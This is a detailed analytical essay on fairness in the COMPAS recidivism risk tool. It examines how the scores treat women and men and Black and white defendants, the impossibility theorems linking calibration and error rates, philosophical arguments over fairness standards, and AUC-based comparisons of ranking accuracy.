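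Hamilton, who had found that High scores overstated the risk of Hispanic defendants, also studied gender in ProPublica's data, as described in *Justice served?* (2019), a Research Outreach feature article that she approved. She applied several measures of fairness and accuracy to the general scores of 6,172 people. COMPAS distinguished recidivists from non-recidivists reasonably well within each sex, but it put too many women in the higher risk groups, and Hamilton concluded that the algorithm is sexist.

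According to the article, 25% of women labeled High on the violent scale committed a new violent offence, compared with 52% of men. If so, the violent scale overstates women's risk, even though women were less likely than men to get a higher violent score after adjustment. The exact numbers are uncertain because the rate for men seems high. Most of the defendants were men, yet Flores and colleagues found rates of 47% for Black defendants and 38% for white defendants with the same label.

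Downey reached a similar conclusion to Hamilton's in *Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2025 version of his analysis. He says that COMPAS is unfair to women because they are less likely than men to be arrested again at every level of predicted risk. He adds that decisions based on the scores will be less effective, because a court that relies on them may jail lower-risk women while releasing higher-risk men. But he ends the article by asking whether equal error rates or equal predictive values are the better standard. The evidence that the scores overstate women's recorded risk relative to men's is strong, but whether that is unfair depends on which standard matters more.

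If police and prosecutors are less likely to charge a woman than a man for the same offence, the true gap in reoffending is smaller than the recorded one. Above the cut-off, the recorded rates are 51% for women and 64% for men. By a rough calculation, unequal charging would explain that whole gap if women who offended faced charges only about four fifths as often as men who offended. Among people labeled Low, the ratio would have to be about three quarters. The Broward data can't rule this out.

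### What equal predictive values would require

Downey also worked out how far the cut-offs would have to move to give women and men the same predictive values. His targets were the values for the whole sample, which are 61% above the cut-off and 69% below it. On his scale, ProPublica's cut-off is 4, because everyone who scores above 4 counts as a predicted recidivist. Men would need a cut-off of about 3.4 and women one of about 6.8. Scores are whole numbers, so no agency could use these cut-offs exactly, but Downey estimated the resulting error rates by interpolating between scores:

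| | Women, cut-off 6.8 | Men, cut-off 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 9.1% | 39.1% |
| False negative rate | 74.2% | 31.0% |

About three quarters of the women who reoffended would fall below the cut-off, and 39% of the men who did not reoffend would be above it.

These cut-offs are further apart than the difference in recorded risk justifies. Women score one to two points higher than men of equal recorded risk, so a score of 4 for a man corresponds to about 5 or 6 for a woman. With cut-offs of 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women, a man who scores 4 would be above his cut-off and a woman who scores 6 would be below hers, although her recorded risk would be at least as high as his.

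This happens because a predictive value is an average over everyone on one side of the cut-off. Even if the cut-off represents the same risk for both sexes, the men above it may have a higher average risk than the women above it. Raising women's cut-off until the averages match would then put some women below their cut-off who are as risky as men above theirs. Anyone who wants courts to treat equal risk equally has a reason to raise women's cut-off by a point or two, but not by three or more.

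### Black women and white women

There is little evidence about how COMPAS scores work for Black women and white women separately. *Equal Confusion Fairness* tests groups defined by both race and sex, but its data include only about 900 women across all races.

ProPublica's regressions can produce a number for each combination. For the same kind of defendant as before, the probabilities of scoring above the cut-off are:

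| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General scale | 17.9% | 21.3% | 25.9% | 30.4% |
| Violent scale | 9.6% | 4.9% | 17.0% | 9.0% |

The figures for Black women assume that being a woman has the same effect on the scores of Black and white defendants. The model doesn't test this assumption, because it only adds one coefficient for being Black to another for being a woman. If being a woman raised the scores of white defendants but not of Black defendants, the model could not detect it.

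If the patterns for race and sex simply combine, Black women would have a high false positive rate, like Black defendants in general, and a given score would also overstate their recorded risk relative to men's. White women would have a lower false positive rate, but their scores would overstate their risk too.

The Broward sample is too small to test this precisely, because only 591 women scored above the cut-off. If 250 of them were Black and 250 white, each group's predictive value would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. A study of that size could probably detect a difference as large as that between women and men, but not one as small as the four-point difference between Black and white defendants.

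### How sex can affect a score

As far as outsiders can tell, neither risk scale uses sex as an input, so a woman and a man who give the same answers get the same raw score. If women reoffend less often than men with the same answers, the scores overstate women's risk relative to men's.

Sex can still affect a person's rank, because the norm groups are separate for women and men. Lightbourne points out in *Damned Lies & Criminal Sentencing Using Evidence-Based Tools* that a man and a woman with identical raw scores may therefore get different ranks.

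Using separate norm groups for women and men can make the problem worse. Suppose that women's raw scores tend to be lower than men's, and that a certain raw score is higher than 65% of the male norm group and 75% of the female one. A man with that raw score gets a 7, which is Medium, while a woman gets an 8, which is High, even though she is probably less likely to reoffend. A rank among women is useful for comparing one woman with another, but it doesn't put women and men on a common scale of risk.

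It is unclear which norm groups Broward used for ProPublica's defendants. In 2010, Blomberg and colleagues wrote that the county's version of COMPAS had no "unique calibrations for males or females". But each of the eight norm groups Northpointe supplied in 2012 covers only one sex. The county may have compared women with a male group or with a local group of its own, or it may have begun using separate groups for men and women after 2010. A woman's score could overstate her risk under any of these arrangements.

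Northpointe also sold a separate assessment for women, which Larson and colleagues say Broward did not use. According to Northpointe's FAQ for agencies, *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), the assessment covers economic marginalisation, trauma, abuse, mental health, dysfunctional relationships, self-efficacy and parental stress. Hamilton thinks COMPAS overpredicted women's risk partly because it lacked factors like these and because Northpointe developed the algorithm mostly on men.

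Her explanation is plausible, but the women's version may not have solved the problem. *Meaning and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales*, a guide available from the State of Michigan, describes the sixteen scales specific to women as need scales, which agencies use to choose treatment. A woman's score for parental stress, for example, may have no effect on her recidivism score. To make a High label mean the same for both sexes, Northpointe would have to change the risk scores. In 2012 the company told agencies that the standard tool "works well between genders and ethnicities".

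### Evidence from other risk tools

The same problem occurs with other tools that leave sex out. Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) studied 14,310 federal offenders assessed with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use to decide who needs intensive services. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises their results. Among offenders with a moderate score, 37% of women were arrested again, compared with 52% of men. The researchers had expected to find little bias by gender. They estimated that, at a given score, men were 1.53 times more likely than women to be arrested for any crime and 2.27 times more likely to be arrested for a violent one.

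Like COMPAS, the PCRA predicted reoffending for both sexes. The relationship between score and rearrest had much the same form for each, but men's risk was higher at every score. An earlier study by Skeem and Lowenkamp found that a given PCRA score meant roughly the same risk for Black and white offenders. So with both tools, the same score means similar risk across races but not across genders.

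The researchers propose keeping one questionnaire but interpreting its scores differently for women and men. A probation officer would know that a moderate score means a 37% chance of rearrest for a woman and 52% for a man. Unlike separate norm groups, this gives the officer risk estimates that can be compared between the sexes.

Evidence on two other tools is similar. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) reports that the Public Safety Assessment, which courts use before trial, has a score for new violent crime that is harsher for women. It recommends considering sex as an input where the law allows. *Comparing meters to yards* uses data on 241,596 young people in ten states to compare methods of building a tool for juvenile offenders. It starts from the premise that supposedly gender-neutral tools often place girls in a higher risk category than their reoffending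 justifies.

### Accuracy against equal treatment

If courts adjusted scores for sex, a man could get a higher score than a woman who had given the same answers. He can't change his sex, and he may reasonably object that the court is punishing him for what other men do. But a woman could also object to a tool that ignores sex, since a court might detain her while releasing a man who is more likely to reoffend. Equal treatment can therefore mean giving the same score for the same answers or making the same decision for the same risk.

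Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp favour taking sex into account. They cite an argument by Frase and colleagues that it may be fair to give women lighter sanctions because their risk is lower, as long as men's sanctions remain proportionate to their current offences and prior convictions. That condition would limit the harm to men but wouldn't remove the difference in treatment.

The best-known legal challenge to COMPAS's use of gender came from a man, Eric Loomis. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. A COMPAS report rated his risk as high on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned the assessment when he ruled out probation. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that taking gender into account violated his right to due process.

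In the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, because the method was secret. Loomis argued that it treated gender as a factor in criminal behaviour. The State replied that the Department of Corrections used the same assessment for everyone and then compared each person with a norm group of the same sex. Loomis objected to both uses of gender.

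The court rejected his argument. It reasoned that because men and women reoffend at different rates, a tool that ignores gender will misclassify both, so using gender promotes accuracy. In support, it quoted an earlier article in which Hamilton called it unjust to ignore gender when predicting recidivism. The court also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender when sentencing him.

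The Wisconsin Supreme Court approved COMPAS's "use of gender" without settling whether the tool treated being male as a risk factor or, as the State described, compared defendants only with others of the same gender. The court's reasoning makes sense for the first use but not the second. If men's raw scores tend to be higher, comparing men only with men lowers their decile scores, and comparing women only with women raises women's scores. That would have helped Loomis, but it would also have hidden some of the difference in risk that the court wanted the tool to reflect.

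The decision also did not settle whether using sex in risk scores violates equal protection, because Loomis did not make that claim. The US Supreme Court has been sceptical of laws that rely on statistics about the sexes. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), it struck down an Oklahoma law that allowed the sale of weak beer to women at 18 but to men only at 21, even though the state offered evidence to justify the difference. Lightbourne argues that such precedents make sex-specific norm groups unconstitutional at sentencing, even if the averages behind them are accurate. Hellman (2020), in *Sex, Causation and Algorithms*, thinks the law is less clear. She notes that states have a practical reason to include sex, because it correlates strongly with crime, and that women may receive lighter sentences and earlier parole if tools don't group them with more violent men.

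Recent policy proposals contain the same conflict. In December 2025, Kraft-Buchman, in *Gender Bias in Judicial Algorithms*, an expert paper for the UN Commission on the Status of Women, recommended that all jurisdictions exclude gender from risk assessments. She also proposed equal false positive and false negative rates for women and men as one measure of success. COMPAS came close to meeting that standard in Broward, yet the paper criticises it for overpredicting women's risk. Excluding gender could also preserve the problem, as the federal results suggest. (The paper cites Hamilton's figures of 25% and 52% as rates of reoffending in general, whereas Research Outreach gives them for violent reoffending.)

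Kraft-Buchman also calls for independent validation studies with public results, which would help under any definition of fairness. Severson's 2026 study of the New Mexico jail is an example of outside researchers checking COMPAS separately by sex. It covers 9,855 bookings of women and 30,315 of men, and its models allow the link between security level and misconduct to differ between the sexes. But it measures misconduct in custody, so it can't show whether a recidivism score now means the same thing for women and men after release.

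## Why the fairness definitions conflict

COMPAS has similar predictive values for Black and white defendants but unequal error rates. For women and men, the error rates are similar and the predictive values differ. Both patterns arise because the groups reoffend at different rates. Two papers from 2016 prove that when these rates differ, no realistic tool can make all of these measures equal across groups.

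### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova's proof, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, needs only the four cells of the error table. Write *p* for a group's base rate, PPV for its positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool puts a share 1 − FNR of them above the cut-off:

*true positives = (1 − FNR) × pN*

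If the PPV is 60%, there are 40 false positives for every 60 true positives. In general:

*false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV) / PPV*

Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

*FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)*

The first factor is the group's odds of reoffending. The Broward figures at ProPublica's cut-off are:

| | p / (1 − p) | (1 − PPV) / PPV | 1 − FNR | Product = FPR |
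|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 44.8% |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 23.5% |
| Women | 0.555 | 0.950 | 0.608 | 32.1% |
| Men | 0.898 | 0.574 | 0.629 | 32.4% |

The products match the false positive rates in the original tables because the identity only rearranges the same counts. The identity shows how the measures constrain one another. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool produces no false positives.

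If a tool had the whole Broward sample's PPV (61.4%) and FNR (37.4%) for both Black and white defendants, its false positive rate would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. If it instead had the whole sample's false positive and false negative rates for both groups, its PPV would be 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants. White defendants above the cut-off would then be less likely to reoffend than Black defendants above it, much as women above the COMPAS cut-off are less likely to reoffend than men above it.

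A designer could also equalise the PPV and false positive rate across groups and let the false negative rates differ. If both groups had the whole sample's PPV and false positive rate, the tool would miss 52% of Black recidivists and 21% of white ones.

Unequal base rates therefore force a choice between fairness definitions, and the outcome for COMPAS differs between race and gender. This could happen without Northpointe intending it. The questionnaire answers seem to capture most of the recorded difference in risk between Black and white defendants, so a given score means about the same for both groups. They capture much less of the difference between women and men.

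Chouldechova also checked the other cut-offs. At ProPublica's cut-off and above, PPV was roughly equal for Black and white defendants, but the error rates differed across the whole range.

In the first version of her paper, she also stated that calibration by group guarantees equal PPVs. It does not, because two groups can have different mixes of scores above the cut-off, and she corrected the error in her 2017 revision. The identity therefore proves a conflict between equal error rates and equal PPVs, but proving a conflict between equal error rates and calibration takes a different argument.

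### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, supplied that argument. Their theorem needs no cut-off. It treats each score as a probability between 0 and 1 and sets three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, 60% of those with a score of 0.6 do, and so on.
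- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who do reoffend have the same average score in each group.

The first condition is stricter than calibration by group because the reoffending rate that groups share at each score must also equal the score. COMPAS decile scores are not probabilities, but an analyst could convert them to probabilities by replacing each decile with its observed reoffending rate.

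Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions in only two cases. One is perfect prediction, where the available facts reveal with certainty who will reoffend. The other is when the groups have equal base rates. A tool may still fail the conditions when base rates are equal, but a score that gives everybody the base rate will meet them, although it is useless for telling people apart.

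The proof is short. By calibration, the scores of the people in a group who share a given score add up to the number of them who reoffend. Ten people with a 0.6, for example, have a total score of 6, and six of them reoffend. Adding up across all scores, the group's total score equals its number of recidivists, *pN*. Now let *x* be the average score of non-recidivists and *y* the average score of recidivists. The total is also the sum of the two classes' scores, so:

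*(1 − p)N × x + pN × y = pN*

Rearranging gives:

*x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)*

The two balance conditions require the average score of non-recidivists, *x*, and the average score of recidivists, *y*, to be the same in both groups. If the groups' odds of recidivism, *p*/(1 − *p*), differ, calibrated scores can meet both conditions only when prediction is perfect, with *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. With the Broward odds, if recidivists of both races averaged 0.55, Black non-recidivists would have to average 0.48 and white non-recidivists 0.29.

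The proof applies however the scores were produced, including when a judge estimates risks by intuition. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can all nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have since proposed many more measures. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, sort most of them into three families:

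| Family | What it requires | Measures used for COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The score is unrelated to group | Share of each group above the cut-off |
| Separation | Among people with the same outcome, the score is unrelated to group | ProPublica's false positive and false negative rates |
| Sufficiency | Among people with the same score, the outcome is unrelated to group | Northpointe's predictive parity; calibration by group |

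Any two of the families conflict, apart from special cases such as equal base rates or perfect prediction.

Independence has had little support in the COMPAS dispute. It suits decisions such as hiring, where the law may call for similar selection rates, but Chouldechova thinks it is hard to justify for predicting recidivism. If groups reoffend at different rates, even a perfectly accurate tool would violate it. The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe is over separation and sufficiency.

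### How large the conflict is

An impossibility theorem does not say whether the unavoidable inequality is large enough to matter. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived a formula for its size. For a yes-no outcome, and a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole:

*imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (group's share of recidivists − group's share of non-recidivists)*

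Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the gap between their reoffending rates among people with the same score. Both are weighted averages, with the most weight on outcomes or scores that have many people from each group. Mean squared error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". If it is above zero, imbalance and miscalibration can't both be zero, which restates the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

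Elzayn and Goldin also give a version for tools that only sort people into two categories. Applied to the Broward tables at ProPublica's cut-off, it gives these results:

| | Black and white defendants | Women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| Share due to unequal error rates | 56% | 3% |
| Share due to unequal predictive values | 44% | 97% |

The disparities by race and gender are therefore only roughly mirror images. Almost all of the gender inequality is in the predictive values, while the racial inequality is divided fairly evenly, partly because Black defendants labeled Low reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants with that label. The 44% would probably be smaller if calculated with all ten scores, because Black and white defendants' reoffending rates are closer at each score than within the broad categories.

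The formula also implies that, for a given population, a more accurate tool has a smaller unfairness budget, so accuracy and fairness can improve together. Elzayn and Goldin trained their own prediction models on the COMPAS data and found that total unfairness fell as they added information and the models became more accurate. Standard methods for reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. They also made the models less accurate, so total unfairness rose.

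A small total can be misleading, though, because unfairness to a group at one score can cancel unfairness in its favour at another. The conflict also depends on treating reoffending as a yes-no outcome. Elzayn and Goldin gave an example with a graded outcome where an imperfect score is both calibrated and balanced, even though the groups' average outcomes differ. A tool that predicted how serious a person's later offences would be might therefore avoid the conflict, but only under special conditions.

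*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. It also finds that the more base rates differ between groups, the more fairness a designer must give up to keep the same predictive power.

### The case for calibration

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue for calibration on the grounds of equal treatment, and Kleinberg and colleagues add a practical reason. If a score of 7 means a higher risk for one group than for another, a judge who knows this has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently by group.

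The philosopher Brian Hedden went further. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration may be necessary for a fair prediction, and that none of the ten other statistical criteria he considers is. He imagines giving each person a coin with a label that states its true chance of landing heads, and then sending people at random to one of two rooms. The prediction method reads each label, uses it as the score, and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It ignores the rooms entirely, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room. Yet its results can look like this:

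| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |

The error rates differ even though the base rates are equal. The predictive values also differ, so Hedden's argument supports calibration but not Northpointe's predictive parity.

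Hedden acknowledges that rooms are unlike races. Nobody has oppressed the people in room A, and being in that room doesn't affect how a coin lands. He replies that a single case of a fair method with unequal error rates is enough to show that fairness doesn't require equal error rates. I find this reply persuasive against the claim that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, but it leaves open whether unequal rates are a sign of unfairness in a real court.

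In *People are not coins*, Hertweck et al. (2023) object that predictions about people differ morally from predictions about coins. The label on a person's coin states that coin's chance of heads, but a recidivism score is inferred from what other people did. Two defendants who both score 7 may therefore differ in ways that COMPAS did not capture, whereas two people whose coins have the same label have the same chance of heads.

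A score can be calibrated and still hide differences in risk within a group. Becker and colleagues point out that a tool can give a group's low-risk and high-risk members the same intermediate score. Suppose half of a group has a 20% risk of reoffending, the other half has a 60% risk, and everyone gets a score of 40%. The score is calibrated, since 40% of the group reoffend. But the low-risk members get a score twice their actual risk, while people with the same 20% risk in another group would get a score of 20% if the tool distinguished between risk levels in that group.

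Hu (2025) disputes the idea that a calibrated score means the same for everyone. According to Hellman's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu argues that a score calibrated for one pair of groups can't be calibrated for every possible group unless it is perfectly accurate. For example, a COMPAS score of 7 means about the same for Black and white defendants but not for women and men. Defenders of calibration therefore need to explain which groups matter and why.

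In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) denies that fairness requires calibration. He argues that people don't usually think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and he sees no reason to hold algorithms to a different standard.

Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. In a footnote, Hedden imagines that the coins have no labels and people know only that coins in one room have a 10% chance of heads and coins in the other have a 30% chance. Calibrated scores would then have to depend on the room, and Hedden would be inclined to use it. COMPAS poses the same problem for gender, since its risk scales apparently leave sex out.

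### Why error rates depend on how risk is spread

Hedden's method makes more mistakes in room B because every coin there is close to the 50% cut-off, while room A has clearer cases. An error rate depends on how close people are to the cut-off, as well as on how the tool treats each person. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality because the rates depend on people far from the margin where a decision would change.

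Suppose that police in Broward had arrested another 1,640 Black people for trivial offences, and that all of them scored Low and were not charged again. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to 23%, the same as for white defendants. ProPublica's main finding would disappear without any improvement in COMPAS, which would have given everyone already in the data the same score.

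Error rates can also be equal when the scores overstate one group's risk. The false positive rate is 32% for both women and men because the scores overstate women's risk relative to men's, which produces extra false positives among women. If both groups had the whole sample's PPV and false negative rate, the false positive rate would be 22% for women and 35% for men.

For reasons like these, Long argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant. Goel, one of Corbett-Davies's co-authors, warns in a talk abstract posted in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. He prefers to treat people of similar risk similarly, but says calibration alone does little to guarantee equitable decisions.

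### The case for equal error rates

The strongest reason to care about false positive rates is what happens to people who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova modelled a simple policy in which everyone above the cut-off receives a harsher penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is:

*(harsh penalty − mild penalty) × (difference in false positive rates)*

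If a score above the cut-off added ten days in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve 4.5 extra days on average, compared with 2.3 for white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, the averages would be 7.2 and 5.2 days. Chouldechova found a considerable gap in false positive rates even among people with few prior offences who were charged with misdemeanours, so serious criminal records don't fully explain why Black defendants would serve more time.

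Northpointe replied that a judge can't tell in advance which defendants won't reoffend. That is true, but it doesn't remove the burden on them. Kleinberg and colleagues write that non-recidivists in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". This argument depends on how the score is used. If people above the cut-off got help finding housing instead of time in jail, a false positive would usually be a benefit.

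Hellman makes a different argument in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She says predictive values help a judge decide what to believe about a person, but fairness is mainly about how to act, which also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A juror who is 75% sure that a man punched someone should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. Hellman therefore uses the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate as a rough indication of how a system weighs the two mistakes. In Broward this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, and 0.8 for women and 0.9 for men.

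A higher number of false positives among Black defendants doesn't mean that COMPAS treats those errors as less serious. As Hellman herself explains, a court that applies the same standard of evidence to everyone will still produce more false positives in a group with more high-risk people. The juror example fits a single risk threshold better than it fits equal error ratios, because a fair juror would require the same degree of certainty for every defendant.

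She concludes that an unequal ratio suggests unfairness but doesn't establish it. The inequality gives officials a reason to check whether the data exaggerate one group's offending. It may also reveal what she calls compounding injustice. Suppose Black defendants left school early because their schools were bad, and a tool counts early school-leaving as a risk factor. A court that relies on the tool's score is using one injustice as grounds for further harm, even if the prediction is accurate.

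According to Hellman's survey, Babic and Johnson King (2025) define fairness as caring equally about each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unequal care. Base rates also affect this ratio, so this evidence calls for the same caution.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a more general principle: people who are alike in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same prospects of benefit or harm, regardless of traits such as race. What this requires depends on what justifies detention. If it is the crime a person would actually commit, the principle leads to equal error rates. If it is the risk a court can reasonably estimate beforehand, the principle leads to equal treatment of people with equal risk, which is closer to the case for calibration. Estimated risk seems the better standard for judging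 a decision at the time it is made, though the standard based on actual crime better describes whom the mistakes harm.

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to satisfy both standards by changing who is compared. According to Hellman's survey, he would match people who are similar in everything except the trait in question, such as race, and compare predictive values and error rates only among those matches. This could remove the conflict by removing the difference in base rates. But Hellman notes that some philosophers doubt whether anyone can isolate race this way. If part of being Black in America is being more exposed to policing, matching people on arrest records removes part of what the comparison should detect.

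The two Broward comparisons make it hard to rely on a single standard. A critic who cares only about error-rate balance has a strong complaint about race and almost none about gender, while the reverse is true for one who cares only about calibration. Objecting to both patterns requires a further reason, and Hellman's concern with past injustice is one candidate. It explains why unequal errors may deserve more scrutiny when they burden Black defendants, without requiring anyone to ignore scores that overstate women's risk.

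Hellman thinks the most promising remedy is a more accurate tool, and that designers could build one by taking race or sex into account. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants, and a tool that ignores race can't account for that difference. Elzayn and Goldin's formula supports her view, since greater accuracy leaves less inequality to divide between the two standards.

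## Ranking accuracy inside each group

Northpointe also argued that COMPAS ranks Black defendants by risk about as well as it ranks white defendants. A tool ranks people well if those who reoffend tend to have higher scores than those who don't. Researchers usually measure this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC covers every possible cut-off, so researchers don't have to decide whether a score of 5 counts as a prediction of reoffending. It also doesn't change merely because reoffending is more common in one group than in another.

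### Drawing the ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of recidivists who score above the cut-off (100% minus the false negative rate).

The curve for COMPAS starts with a cut-off above 10, where both rates are zero because nobody scores that high. The cut-off then drops one score at a time, so that only 10s count as predictions of reoffending, then 9s and 10s, and so on until even a 1 counts and both rates are 100%. Each step adds a point to the graph, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, and straight lines join the points. At ProPublica's cut-off, the point for the whole Broward sample has a false positive rate of 32% and a true positive rate of 63%.

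A score unrelated to reoffending would pick up recidivists and non-recidivists at the same rate, so its curve would be a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 below it. A perfect score would pick up every recidivist before any non-recidivist, so its curve would go straight up the left side and then along the top, with an area of 1 below it.

### From an area to a probability

A single step of the curve shows why the area is also a probability. When the cut-off drops to take in people who scored 6, the curve moves right by the share of non-recidivists with a 6 and up by the share of recidivists with a 6. The area under this piece of the curve is:

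*share of non-recidivists with a 6 × (share of recidivists above 6 + ½ × share of recidivists with a 6)*

Now pick one recidivist and one non-recidivist at random. The expression above is the chance that the non-recidivist has a 6 and the recidivist has a higher score, plus half the chance that both have a 6. Adding up the pieces for all ten scores gives:

*AUC = chance that the recidivist scores higher + ½ × chance that they tie*

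Counting a tie as half is equivalent to breaking it with a coin toss. This matters on a short scale, where ties are common. Flores and colleagues published counts for the Low, Medium and High labels of 5,278 Black and white defendants. By those counts, a random recidivist has a higher label than a random non-recidivist 51% of the time, the same label 34% of the time and a lower one 15% of the time. The AUC of the labels is therefore 0.68. The AUC of the full ten-point scores is 0.71 in the same sample, because many people who share a label have different scores. If ties counted as full successes, the labels' AUC would be 0.85, and a tool that gave everybody a 5 would have the maximum AUC of 1.

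### Northpointe's accuracy equity

Northpointe reported a within-group AUC of 0.693 for white defendants and 0.692 for Black defendants on the general scale. The p-value for the difference was 0.924, so if the true AUCs were identical, about 92% of samples would show a gap at least that large. The company called this similarity "accuracy equity".

Flores and colleagues got nearly the same result from ProPublica's data, with 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. On the violent scale they found 0.68 and 0.70. Neither difference was significant. In their view, these results contradicted ProPublica's conclusions about racial bias.

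It doesn't contradict ProPublica's error rates, though. Two groups can have almost the same curve and still be at different points on it. The counts from Flores and colleagues give two points for each race:

| Scores counted as predictions of reoffending | Group | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High only | White | 5% | 20% |
| High only | Black | 14% | 38% |
| Medium or High | White | 22% | 50% |
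| Medium or High | Black | 42% | 72% |

All four points would fit on a single smooth curve. At either cut-off, the point for Black defendants is further along the curve, where the tool flags a larger share of the people who reoffend and of those who don't. ProPublica compared the groups' positions at one cut-off, while Northpointe compared the areas under their curves, and both sets of numbers are correct.

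ProPublica objected that Northpointe's smoothed ROC curves hid differences between the races. This is a fair criticism of the graph, because smoothing suits continuous scores and decile scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Two groups can also have equal AUCs but different curves. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) warns that AUC comparisons can mislead when the curves cross, because the group ranked more accurately at high scores may be ranked less accurately at low ones. But smoothing can't explain the similar AUCs that Flores and colleagues found with the decile scores.

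Accuracy equity is less certain for the labels than for the scores. By the same counts, the within-group AUC of the Low, Medium and High labels is about 0.65 for white defendants and 0.68 for Black defendants, a gap just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.07). Two thirds of white defendants are labeled Low, so a white recidivist and a white non-recidivist have the same label 45% of the time, compared with 31% for Black defendants. A judge who looks only at the label may therefore get slightly less help in distinguishing between white defendants than between Black defendants.

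### Why ProPublica's figures were lower

Larson and colleagues had published a similar comparison in May 2016, with lower numbers. They reported a concordance of 63.6% for all defendants, 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants, and 65.1% on the violent scale. Concordance extends AUC to account for the time until a new charge. Among pairs where the records show who faced a new charge sooner, it is the share in which that person also had the higher score, with tied scores counted as half.

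Part of the shortfall comes from grouping the scores into Low, Medium and High. Larson and colleagues calculated the 63.6% concordance from those three categories, and it rose to 66.4% when they used all ten scores.

The rest probably comes from the survival data, which covered 10,314 people, some of them followed for less than two years. Concordance also compares recidivists with one another, and ranking people by how soon they will reoffend is harder than separating those who will reoffend from those who won't. If one man faces a new charge after two months and another after twenty, the pair counts as correctly ranked only if the first man has the higher score. A two-year AUC excludes this pair because both men are recidivists.

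Northpointe complained that ProPublica had used different samples with disparate results. ProPublica acknowledged that the survival model showed lower accuracy but said it had used the most complete data the method allowed. The choice of sample hardly affects the comparison by race. Concordance differed by only 0.2 percentage points between races, and Larson and colleagues described the score's predictive accuracy as consistent between them, so ProPublica and Northpointe agreed on this narrow point.

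Northpointe also accused the reporters of treating concordance as "percent accuracy". ProPublica replied that it never used that phrase in its methodology, and that Northpointe had itself called concordance a measure of "predictive accuracy" in 2008. A concordance of 63.6% means that the labels put 63.6% of pairs in the right order, counting each tie as half. Either phrase could be misread to mean that COMPAS was right about 63.6% of defendants.

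The two sides also judged these numbers on different scales. Larson and colleagues quote a rule of thumb from Northpointe's study, under which 0.70 or above is satisfactory and 0.60 to 0.70 is low to moderate. Flores and colleagues use benchmarks of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71 for small, medium and large effects. An AUC of 0.69 is therefore "low to moderate" on the first scale and nearly "large" on the second, but neither label shows whether the tool is good enough to help a court decide who stays in jail.

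### Women and men

COMPAS also ranks women about as well as men. In his notebook for Elements of Data Science, Downey calculated an AUC of 0.708 for men, 0.693 for women and 0.706 for all 7,214 defendants. The difference of 0.015 between men and women has a standard error of about 0.017 by the standard formula for AUCs, so it could easily be due to chance.

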